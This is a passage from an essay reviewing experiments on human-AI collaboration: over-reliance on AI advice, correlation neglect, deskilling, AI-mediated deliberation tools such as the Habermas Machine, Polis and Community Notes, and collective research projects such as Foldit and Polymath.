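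*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) did include that condition, using newer models. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass," and after each guess received a score for how close its meaning was to the target. A correct guess scored about 202. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each round began with the best guess so far. In one condition, a different person played each round. In another, one person played all ten. In a third, every player was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from June 2025, and in the fourth, people and Gemini took rounds at random. The experiment had 503 human participants, and the researchers didn't tell those in the mixed groups that some guesses might come from an AI.

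The researchers averaged the best score from each round. Mixed groups scored 87.8 and all-AI groups 65.3, while the two human conditions fell in between. The AI players kept guessing words close to the hint, even when the hint was poor. If the best guess so far was a musical instrument, they tried more musical instruments. People were more willing to try something unrelated. In an all-AI game, 37 percent of the words were different from one another, compared with 58 percent in a mixed game.

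Mixing people with AI mostly improved the AI's scores. Gemini scored much better when people had played some of the earlier rounds, while people scored about the same whether or not their group contained AI. Groups of different people also caught up with the mixed groups by the last two rounds, so the mixed groups' advantage was reaching good answers sooner. All-human groups did about as well on the final answer, which is all that matters for a vaccine design.

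Using different AI models together also helped, but less. A mixture of Gemini and GPT-5.1 scored 72.8. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, scored 64.1 alone, no better than the older model. More randomness, a full history of earlier guesses, and written advice from earlier players didn't help the AI groups either.

This is one of the few trials in which mixed groups of people and AI beat both people alone and AI alone on a group task. But the AI players were models that answered each prompt with a single word. The game calculated its scores from a standard set of numerical word meanings, so a simple program with the same numbers could find almost any hidden word after a few guesses by eliminating words that don't fit the scores. An agent that could write and run such a program would make both the people and the chatbots unnecessary. The mixed groups' wider search may well carry over to problems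 without such a shortcut, but a word game isn't enough evidence for that.

### Trusting too much and too little

The contrast between Zöller's merged lists and the disappointing results with AI advice suggests that much of the trouble comes from how people use that advice. The obvious danger is over-reliance, or accepting AI answers that should be rejected. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. They designed the questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong. With AI available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Paying them for accuracy and penalizing mistakes reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

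These experiments can't show whether AI helps overall, because the advice was always wrong. They do show that people given wrong advice are less likely to say "I don't know", which is a useful safeguard. When an analyst admits to not knowing, the ministry looks for someone who does, but it stops looking if the analyst confidently gives a wrong answer.

When AI advice is a normal mixture of right and wrong, overall accuracy can hide the harm done by the wrong advice. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 416 people judged whether an AI system's answers were acceptable. People working alone judged 62.5 percent correctly, while people with one of two AI assistants judged 61.7 or 64.5 percent correctly. But assisted people did better when the AI was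 right and much worse when it was wrong, and the share of mistakes they caught fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. For a proposal that relies on people to check machines, the share of mistakes caught matters most, since a single missed error can do far more harm than many correct approvals do good.

People can also trust AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people reacted too weakly to AI predictions, largely because they were overconfident about their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. So the same person can ignore good advice on one question and make too little effort on the next. Telling people to trust AI more, or to trust it less, will fix one of these mistakes but worsen the other.

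### Mistaking an echo for a second opinion

A subtler mistake is to count the same evidence twice, which economists call correlation neglect. Suppose a doctor thinks a scan favors cancer by 2 to 1, but the patient's history favors no cancer by 3 to 1. Together these give odds of 2 to 3, or a 40 percent chance of cancer, so the doctor leans against the diagnosis. An AI system that has seen only the scan then reports odds of 2 to 1 for cancer. The doctor has already counted the scan, so the report adds nothing new. But a doctor who treats it as an independent opinion will double the odds to 4 to 3, a 57 percent chance, and change a sensible decision.

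Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In their model, the person and the AI each see some of the available clues. A number λ (lambda) gives the share of the AI's clues that the person already has, so at λ = 0.5 half of what the AI knows is new to the person. Someone who neglects the overlap adds up the two sets of evidence using

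person's evidence + β × AI's evidence,

where β (beta) measures trust. At β = 1 the person takes the AI's evidence at full strength, and at β = 0.5 at half strength.

They proved that an AI system can make such a person less accurate whenever λ is above 1 − β/2 and the system is weak enough. For someone with full trust, the first condition means that they already have more than half of the AI's clues. If a person with full trust is right 76 percent of the time alone and λ = 0.9, the model's formulas imply that an AI system makes this person less accurate when it is right less than about 74 percent of the time. When it is right more than about 77 percent of the time, it does better alone than the two do together. The two together do better than either alone only between those figures. With λ = 0.5, the AI never makes this person less accurate, and the two together do better than either alone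 until the AI is right about 82 percent of the time.

Distrust offers some protection. Someone who gives the AI's evidence half the weight it deserves is at risk only when λ is above 0.75. But distrust also wastes good advice, so the AI alone overtakes the combination sooner.

In the example with λ = 0.9, double-counting lowers the person's accuracy by at most about one percentage point, from 76 to 75 percent. Real cases could be worse, because the model assumes that the person knows how reliable both sources are. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis, and suggests that the software could display its uncertainty and prompt the radiologist to look for other information.

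Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on math, physics and moral reasoning, then saw an AI's response and could change their answers. The AI models dated from 2024. On average, people improved from 61 to 82 percent correct. Those using GPT-4o, the stronger model, reached 85.1 percent, below the 88.4 percent GPT-4o scored alone. Those using the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b reached 79.5 percent, about the same as the 78.7 percent it scored alone.

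Most of the shortfall came from people relying too little on the AI. They gave its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (β = 0.285). When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they adopted its answer about 70 percent of the time. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right followed GPT-4o in 92 percent of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7 percent. With Llama, the same rule did worse than the real people, perhaps because people could read Llama's reasoning and see when it made no sense.

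The data also showed that people didn't ignore the overlap completely, but not how much of it they noticed. The overlap was small, with λ estimated at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was highest in math, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. So the experiment offers little evidence on how much harm double-counting does in practice. The problem may be more serious among experts who look at the same material as the AI. In a 2023 study, Agarwal and other economists found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap with what they already knew. Unless the radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

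None of these trials tested whether group members who all consulted the same assistant made the same mistakes. Such groups would be common if every ministry bought the same software.

### What people can do after the AI is gone

People can check an AI system's work only if they can do some of that work themselves. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments, with 1,222 people, that tested whether using AI weakens that ability. Participants worked on problems for about ten minutes, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve unaided.

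In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of the final problems, compared with 74 percent for people who had never had it. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20 percent compared with 11 percent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people with AI could solve those without knowing any math, so the AI group may have included more people who were bad at fractions.

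The second and largest experiment fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap in correct answers was smaller, at 71 percent for the AI group against 77 percent for the control group, but still statistically significant. The difference in skipping, 10 percent against 7, was not significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76 percent correctly against 89, and skipped 8 percent against 1. The evidence for lower performance is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence that people give up more easily is weaker.

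How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 percent who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. Those who had AI available and didn't use it solved 89 percent. But people chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for hints may simply have been more motivated, even though the groups had scored about the same on the pretest.

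It is hard to tell lost skill from missed practice. People without AI worked through a dozen fraction problems and saw the correct solution after each mistake, while many people with AI just copied answers. Those who copied would do worse on the test even if using AI had not reduced their skill. The researchers tested people only immediately afterward, so nobody knows how long the difference lasts. The age of the model, GPT-5 (released in August 2025), hardly matters here because the researchers gave it the correct solutions in advance, so a newer model would have given the same answers.

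For a profession, missed practice could be just as damaging as lost skill. Epidemiologists who start their careers with a capable assistant may never do enough unaided work to learn to recognize a bad model. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which high-school students who practiced math with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that guided students instead of giving answers partly avoided the harm. Organizations could also require some unaided work, as airlines make pilots practice flying by hand, but that would take time, and a group competing with autonomous agents has little to spare.

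### Does the gain disappear as machines improve?

The meta-analysis found synergy where people were stronger and losses where AI was stronger. As AI improves, the same people would probably move from synergy to losses. Kong and colleagues' formulas can be used to calculate how fast.

Suppose a person is right 76 percent of the time and already has 30 percent of the AI's clues. The table shows how often the two would be right together if they combined their evidence perfectly, if the person trusted the AI fully but ignored the overlap, and if the person ignored the overlap and gave the AI only as much weight as people did in ChatBench.

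| AI alone | Combined perfectly | Full trust, overlap ignored | ChatBench weight, overlap ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 81% | 81% | 79% |
| 84% | 85% | 85% | 82% |
| 89% | 89% | 88% | 84% |

When the person and the AI are equally good, even someone who uses the advice badly gains from it. When the AI is right 89 percent of the time, combining the two perfectly adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the AI's accuracy, and a person who gives the advice too little weight loses five points. That person still does much better than without the AI, so a study that compared only people with and without AI would show a growing benefit as the AI improved.

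The gain vanishes here because λ stays fixed while the AI's knowledge grows, so the AI ends up with nearly all the clues the person has. Kong and colleagues expect this, on average, if an AI system improves by learning more of a field's clues at random. It need not happen if developers train systems to supply what people lack, or if people keep discovering things the AI can't. This matches the theory section's condition for useful human partners.

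The trials can't confirm the trend, because nobody has given the same people the same task with several generations of models and measured all three scores each time. ChatBench comes closest, and people did fall further behind its stronger model, but it compared only two models, both from 2024. In the word game, a newer model did no better alone than an older one, so a later release date doesn't guarantee that people will have less to add. In Brodeur's trial, people gained nothing from a weak assistant, so synergy isn't guaranteed even when people are ahead of the AI.

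Most of these experiments also gave people and AI the same material, such as an exam question or a written case. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out anything people could find out for themselves, as the nurse did when she saw the flooded bridge. Trials that let participants gather their own evidence would give people a better chance, although an agent that can phone the nurse might learn the same thing.

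## Trials and public use of structured deliberation

Most of the trials so far posed questions with a correct answer that researchers could check. They can't check an answer to who should get a scarce vaccine first in the same way, because it depends partly on what people will accept. Groups can work out a position on such questions through structured deliberation, in which a moderator or a program enforces rules for the discussion.

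Structured deliberation can take many years. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States replaced its rules for deciding who receives a donated kidney. Patients, doctors and others argued over the trade-offs in many rounds of consultation and ended with a formula that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised the formula, but the process took 20 years.

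Unstructured discussion is quicker, but it can polarize people. *The Empty Chair* (2025) cites an event in Colorado where people discussed three political issues in like-minded groups. Afterward, the liberals were further to the left and the conservatives further to the right.

### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to estimate what the whole public would think if everyone could consider an issue under good conditions. Organizers first survey a random sample of the public. The participants then read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, discuss the proposals in small, mixed groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. Afterward they answer the same survey questions again, and Fishkin treats these second answers as the estimate.

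In June 2025, 175 registered voters spent four days in Philadelphia discussing 65 proposals. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 25 to 50 percent, with large increases in both parties. Support for free college tuition fell from 59 to 47 percent as people considered the cost. The share who said they respected opposing views rose from 72 to 91 percent. The lab, which Fishkin directs, helped run the event. Its announcement compares the voters only with their own earlier answers, so some of the change could come from the news that week or from a wish to please the hosts.

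An earlier and larger poll had a control group. Fishkin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, report that in 2021, 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy by video in 104 small groups, while 661 others only answered the questionnaires. A program moderated the groups. It gave speakers turns of 45 seconds, prompted people who had said little, stepped in when someone was uncivil, and asked the group whether it had covered the arguments before moving on. (Even turn-taking is also one of the things that earlier experiments linked to a group's general ability.)

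Opinions shifted significantly, compared with the control group, on 22 of the 27 questions that most divided the parties. On many questions, Republican support for climate action rose from about 35 percent to 55 percent or more, though most Republicans remained wary of a firm 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas. Democrats became more favorable to new nuclear plants. The effect also seems to have lasted. A year later, participants who thought climate was important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, a link that did not appear in the control group.

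This is good evidence that the event changed minds. But the two groups were separate samples, and people who agree to spend a weekend on climate policy may be more open to persuasion than people who only fill in a survey. Almost all the movement was toward doing more about climate change. That could be because informed people tend to favor it. But whoever writes the briefing has a good deal of power over the result, so the shift could also be due to how the briefing and the experts presented the issue.

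### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind program that writes text meant for a group to agree on. It is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The group's members never talk to one another, because the program deals with each of them privately, as some human mediators do.

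Suppose five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each spends five minutes writing a private opinion of up to 200 words. A language model turns the five opinions into many candidate group statements, with different wordings and compromises. A second model then predicts how each person would rank the statements, based on that person's opinion.

The program counts these predicted rankings as ballots using the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting that compares candidates two at a time. A statement that would beat every other one in a head-to-head vote wins. Nearly identical statements don't split the vote, which is important when one model has written them all.

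The five people then rank some of the candidates themselves. Each writes a private critique of the winner, such as "this ignores 16-year-olds who already pay tax." The models repeat the procedure with the critiques included, and the people rank the revised statements. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents. The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups totaling 439 people. One member of each group acted as the mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing statements the others would like. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 percent longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human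 mediators weren't professionals and had no critiques to work from, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of an issue and the percentage on the other. A group split three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides usually moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise equals one person changing sides in one of every five groups. In the first of three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

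Another 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions and came no closer to agreement, so the mediation had an effect beyond telling people what others thought. But views also converged in the rounds where people preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the private procedure may matter more than having a machine run it.

The researchers then recruited 200 people representative of the UK population for three one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent. Nobody seemed to change their mind about Brexit. The sessions had no expert testimony, which real citizens' assemblies usually include.

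These sessions, held in 2023, used a language model that is now very old. Newer models should write better statements, although the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than the researchers' own smaller model when they tested it without special training.

Later trials have mostly tested a different kind of tool, AI facilitators that join a live discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, Parisi, Thain and colleagues had 879 people in groups of three divide real donations among charities after five minutes of online chat. The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, yet people preferred having one. They said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts showed that members didn't share the talking any more equally. A facilitator might do more in a longer meeting, but the result suggests that how much people like these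 tools is a poor measure of how well they work.

### Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

Thousands of people can take part in a consultation if they don't have to be online at the same time. Polis is free software that shows people short statements about an issue, one at a time. They can agree, disagree or pass, and they can add statements, but they can't reply to each other, so they can't get into arguments.

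Polis places people on a map according to their votes, with those who vote alike close together. It reduces the map to two dimensions and divides the people into two to five groups, without anyone having to state their party. It then highlights statements that each group particularly likes and statements that probably have support in every group, which it calls "group informed consensus" (*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, 2025).

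The simplest way to score support across groups is to rank each statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), which reports on work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, describes this rule and the more complicated one Community Notes uses.

Community Notes is a system on the social network X in which users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. Its program predicts each rating with a formula, which *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives as

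predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

In this formula, μ is how favorably people rate notes in general, i_u is how generous this rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is in itself. f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The program finds the values that best fit all the ratings. X shows a note publicly only if i_n is at least 0.40.

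Suppose 100 people rate two notes, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. Ninety of them lean left (f_u = 1) and ten lean right (f_u = −1). They are equally generous, so i_u is 0 for everyone, and μ is 0.2. Everyone on the left rates note A helpful, and everyone on the right rates it unhelpful. On each side, 70 percent rate note B helpful.

For note A, the formula has to give 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0. The solution is i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5, and X doesn't show the note. For note B, both sides average 0.7, so f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.5, and X shows it. Note A has 90 percent approval and loses to a note with 70 percent, because the program puts approval down to shared viewpoint where it can. The simpler rule agrees, since A's lowest rate of approval in any group is zero and B's is 70 percent. (The real program also penalizes large values,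 which this example ignores.)

The rule makes it hard for one side to take over the system by turning up in greater numbers. But according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's version represents viewpoint with a single number. A note that splits people by age or religion could pass as common ground if that split has little to do with the main political divide.

Raters also have a reason to guess what others will say. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) notes that raters may get negative feedback for calling a note helpful if the system later classifies it as unhelpful. This could discourage careless ratings, but it also makes the ratings less independent.

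### What governments did with the results

Polis is best known for its role in vTaiwan, a public consultation process that grew out of Taiwan's protest movement of 2014. In its most famous case, on how to regulate Uber, vTaiwan combined Polis with several other methods. By its own count in 2018, vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, about 80 percent of which had led to government action. But "action" can mean much less than a law, and in some cases the government might have acted without the consultation.

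Citizens' assemblies take longer and usually produce detailed recommendations. A randomly chosen group meets over several weekends, hears from experts and votes. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 deliberative assemblies worldwide, which governments and other organizations have used to inform decisions. Some assemblies also use software to hear from people who aren't members. Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) reports that Austria's 2022 climate assembly ran alongside five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants.

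France's Citizens' Convention for Climate is the best-known case of recommendations that a government mostly didn't follow. Its 150 members made 149 proposals in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly through regulation, but he ruled out three almost at once. The following year, the French news site Reporterre calculated that the government had adopted about 10 percent of the proposals unchanged and rejected about half. The government's own figure for adopted proposals was much higher because it included those adopted in part.

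Ireland's assembly had more influence. It recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on most abortions, and in a 2018 referendum about two-thirds of voters agreed. Parliament then changed the law. The referendum made the recommendation binding and let people outside the assembly decide.

People remember these two cases for being unusually disappointing or unusually successful, so they don't give a general success rate. But they show that an assembly can do its job well and still depend on politicians for the next step. Supporters reply that most assemblies only set out to advise, and that elected governments should keep the final say. That is reasonable, but it means an assembly's agreement removes only one obstacle. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation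 with AI. Faster software could therefore leave ministries with more recommendations than they can handle.

### Who takes part and who steers

People who choose to join a consultation are rarely typical of the public. In December 2024, vTaiwan held a consultation on AI regulation. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), 104 people voted online and 44 people who had signed themselves up attended a workshop. A statement can be popular with every group in such a consultation and still be unpopular in the country. Adding more participants wouldn't solve this if they were the same kinds of people.

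Random sampling does a lot to make a deliberation representative, but people can still decline the invitation, and using AI may lead more of them to do so. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. An assembly on AI policy that used an AI moderator could therefore lose many critics of AI, whose views would be especially important to include.

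Even a perfect sample leaves out nearly everyone, and the philosopher Cristina Lafont asks why those people should accept the result, particularly if the participants changed their minds and no longer think as the public does. Fishkin and colleagues answer that the sample shows what the public would think under good conditions, and that the media can spread the reasons behind its conclusions. They also want to use automated moderators to bring far more people into the discussion. This last answer is the strongest because it would give people a say rather than just an explanation, but nobody has tried it with a whole country.

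The moderator can also influence what people decide. In the charity experiment, AI facilitators shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, even though overall agreement didn't change. Participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators had this influence. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found in simulations that small AI biases can grow as they spread through a social network. It also audited a feature on X that explains posts, and found that the feature leaned anti-abortion on posts about abortion because of one part of the instructions X had given the model.

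Even software without a language model can steer people. Gelauff worked out how Polis decides which statement to show next. If two otherwise similar statements have ten votes each, one that everyone agreed with gets 121 times the priority of one that everyone disagreed with. At 30 votes each, the ratio is 961. Participants therefore tend to see popular statements, and they may seem to agree more than they do. A bug switched this rule off from March 2025 to July 2026. The number of opinion groups that Polis reports is also unreliable. When Gelauff recalculated it from the final votes in 112 conversations, the result matched Polis's number in only 70.

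Human moderators also have biases, which are harder to audit than a machine's. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found no significant link between the side that the Habermas Machine's statements favored and the direction in which groups' views moved. Minority opinions made up 29 percent of the total and had a proportionate weight of 29 percent in the first statements. That weight rose to 36 percent after the critiques. A 2026 follow-up by the same team suggests letting people see and correct the rankings the machine predicts for them.

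These safeguards seem worth having, but a biased program is more dangerous than an equally biased human moderator, who can mislead only one table. If the same program moderates all 104 tables, they may all lean the same way, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation. Organizers could reduce this correlated error, described in the theory section, by giving different tables different moderators.

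### Agreement that says little

Choosing statements for wide approval may favor ones that commit nobody to anything. Any group would probably approve "We should distribute vaccines fairly," but it wouldn't help a clinic decide whom to call first. According to the 2026 follow-up, the Habermas Machine could produce bland statements if developers simply scaled it up to large groups. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment on how groups settle on shared expressions. When AI agents took part, groups could converge strongly, but on more abstract and less informative wording.

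So far, outside readers have rated the Habermas Machine's statements as clearer and more informative than those of the human mediators. The program can also report what a group agrees on and where it still disagrees, which is often more useful than one sentence that everyone can sign. For larger groups, Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages. People could check each stage, though every round of compromise might also remove more detail. An easy way to test how much participants agree would be to ask them afterward how their statement applies to a specific case and compare their answers.

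Some critics object to the goal itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted to organize deliberation around consensus, and that a program designed to maximize approval may conflict with people reasoning freely together. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) describes the machine as an attempt to solve a political problem with technology. A conflict over who pays for power lines is partly about money and power, and better wording won't compensate the people who lose. But a clear statement of what people disagree about can still help them bargain.

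### Whether the agreed answer is correct

Studies of deliberation seldom check whether the group was right. Questions of value may have no right answer to check against, but most public decisions also depend on facts. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so five people who wrongly believe that a vaccine is dangerous could get a well-written statement that repeats the error. Community Notes has a better record on accuracy. *Community Notes* (2025) cites research which found that, in at least some domains, notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate.

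The best evidence on whether AI help leads groups to correct decisions comes from a hidden-profile experiment, in which each member holds facts the others need. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. In some groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and occasionally summarized it, prompted a quiet member or argued for another candidate. It didn't know which candidate was best. Of the groups without GPT-5, 32.6 percent chose correctly, compared with 56.5 percent of the groups with it, whether it messaged the whole group or each member privately.

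This is a large improvement for a program that supplied no answers, though the true size of the improvement is quite uncertain with only 46 groups in each condition. Part of the improvement may come from members agreeing more often, because a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. But groups whose facilitator addressed everyone also shared more of the private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7, which suggests that they reasoned better too.

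An autonomous agent with everyone's facts would have solved this task immediately by counting each candidate's best ratings. The experiment is more relevant to cases where people hold facts that no system has recorded and will share them only if asked.

### Can people delegate their consent?

If an autonomous agent worked out the best order for vaccinating a country, it would have solved a hard problem, but the public would not yet have agreed to the plan. Similarly, a surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. Public agreement is part of the goal because people are more likely to follow a plan they have accepted, and because they have a right to a say in what happens to them.

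The Habermas Machine already predicts how people will vote, so designers may want to skip the real vote. *Habermolt* (2026) moves partly in this direction by proposing that AI representatives deliberate on participants' behalf. It points out that AI has made mediators much faster but hasn't reduced the work for participants, who still have to read, write and come back.

One problem with AI representatives is that people change their minds when they deliberate. In Pennsylvania, support for low-skilled visas rose by 25 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the participants would have had a representative that no longer reflected their opinion by the end. A better model might predict the change, but the participants still wouldn't have heard the other side's reasons, and they might not accept a conclusion they hadn't thought through.

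Still, people can sometimes delegate consent. Voters do it whenever they elect a parliament, and patients can appoint someone to decide for them. In both cases, people choose their representative and can usually replace them. An AI representative might be acceptable on the same terms, especially for minor decisions that few people have time to consider, but an agent does not gain that authority just by being right.

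People's role in solving civilizational problems is most secure in reaching agreement, because more capable machines don't make people's consent any less necessary. The need for consent is a weaker argument for limiting AI to tools, because an autonomous agent could organize the meetings, brief the participants, draft the proposals and revise them overnight, and still leave the vote to people.

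## Open research problems: the record of groups and of autonomous systems

A proof or a vaccine can work no matter who finds it, and nobody has to consent to it first, so machines could in principle make all such discoveries. The best evidence of how far they have come is their record on open research problems, whose answers nobody knew when the work began.

Groups and machines have mostly worked on different problems, so a fair comparison must consider not only what each has solved but also how many people took part, how long the work took, what it cost, who chose the approach, and how the answer could be checked. Both records are biased toward successes, because people seldom write up online projects that fizzle out and AI companies choose which results to announce.

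### Protein shapes, from a game and from a program

Foldit is an online game that researchers at the University of Washington released in 2008. Players drag and twist a model of a protein, and a program scores each shape by how stable it should be. In 2011 the researchers asked players to model an enzyme from a monkey virus. Biologists had failed for more than a decade to work out its structure, and automated methods had also failed. Within three weeks, one team of players produced a model good enough for the researchers to interpret their X-ray data and solve the structure. Khatib and colleagues reported the result in *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game players* (2011). The players had improved one another's models in turn, much like the relay in Hong and Page's simulation.

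AlphaFold soon made this skill much less valuable. In a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. By 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. When the Nobel committee gave AlphaFold's developers a share of the 2024 chemistry prize, it said that more than two million people in 190 countries had used the system.

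AlphaFold is probably the best single case for narrow tools. It does one job, and biologists choose the protein and decide what to do with the answer. It also depended on a collective effort, because DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century and shared publicly. But finding a protein's shape is only an early step toward a drug, and AlphaFold helps much less with the later ones. A narrow tool can also replace a group instead of helping it. Foldit's players had already moved on to designing proteins that don't exist in nature, and 56 of the 146 designs that researchers tested by 2019 folded stably.

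### Mathematics in public

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on a blog whether a large group could do mathematics together in public comments. Readers tried to find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns patterns in something like many-dimensional tic-tac-toe. In *Massively collaborative mathematics* (2009), Gowers and Michael Nielsen report that 27 people had the main argument after 37 days and about 800 substantive comments. They had almost no tools beyond a blog and a wiki.

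This was the first Polymath project. The eighth began after Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Within a year, using a new method from James Maynard, the group had reduced that bound to 246. Other projects stalled. The fifth stopped without solving its problem, though the mathematician Terence Tao published a solution in 2015 that built on the group's work.

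The bbchallenge community took on a problem about Turing machines, simple models of a computer that follow a short table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Some of these machines stop and others run forever. The fifth Busy Beaver number is the most steps that a machine with five internal states and two symbols can take before stopping, starting from a blank tape. A machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps had been known since about 1990. Proving that this was the maximum required showing that every such machine still running after that many steps would run forever.

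The group began in 2022 and finished in 2024. Members wrote programs that each recognized certain kinds of endless behavior, and worked out separate arguments for a few difficult machines. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that covers 181,385,789 machines and gives the first new Busy Beaver number in over 40 years. Several of the 19 named authors use pseudonyms, such as mxdys and savask. The proof checker Coq has verified every step, so it doesn't matter who they are, though a journal might otherwise hesitate to trust a proof of this size from an unknown person.

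### Twenty-two million questions about algebra

The most carefully documented example of a large group using narrow tools is the Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao launched in September 2024. It studied laws about operations that combine two things to get a third, such as the commutative law, which says that the order doesn't matter, and the associative law, which says that the grouping doesn't matter (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, *The Equational Theories Project*, 2025). For every ordered pair of the 4,694 simplest laws, the project asked whether the first implies the second, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

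For example, rock, paper, scissors shows that the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law. Suppose combining two different objects gives the winner, and combining an object with itself gives the same object. The order doesn't matter, so the commutative law holds. But (rock with paper) with scissors gives scissors, while rock with (paper with scissors) gives rock, so the associative law fails. The same table of nine results disproves every other implication from a law that holds for it to a law that doesn't.

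Participants divided the work largely by method, with different people developing techniques that settled different parts of the 22 million implications. One approach was to test all of the about 4.3 billion such tables with up to four objects, which took 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 tables refuted 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications.

Most of the true implications, about 8.2 million in all, also needed no separate proof. Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 can hold only if there is just one object, and in that case every law holds. Each of the 1,496 therefore implies all the others, which accounts for about seven million of the true implications. Many more followed from implications already proved, because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Only 10,657 needed a direct proof, and automated theorem provers (programs that search for a chain of logical steps) found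 such proofs very quickly.

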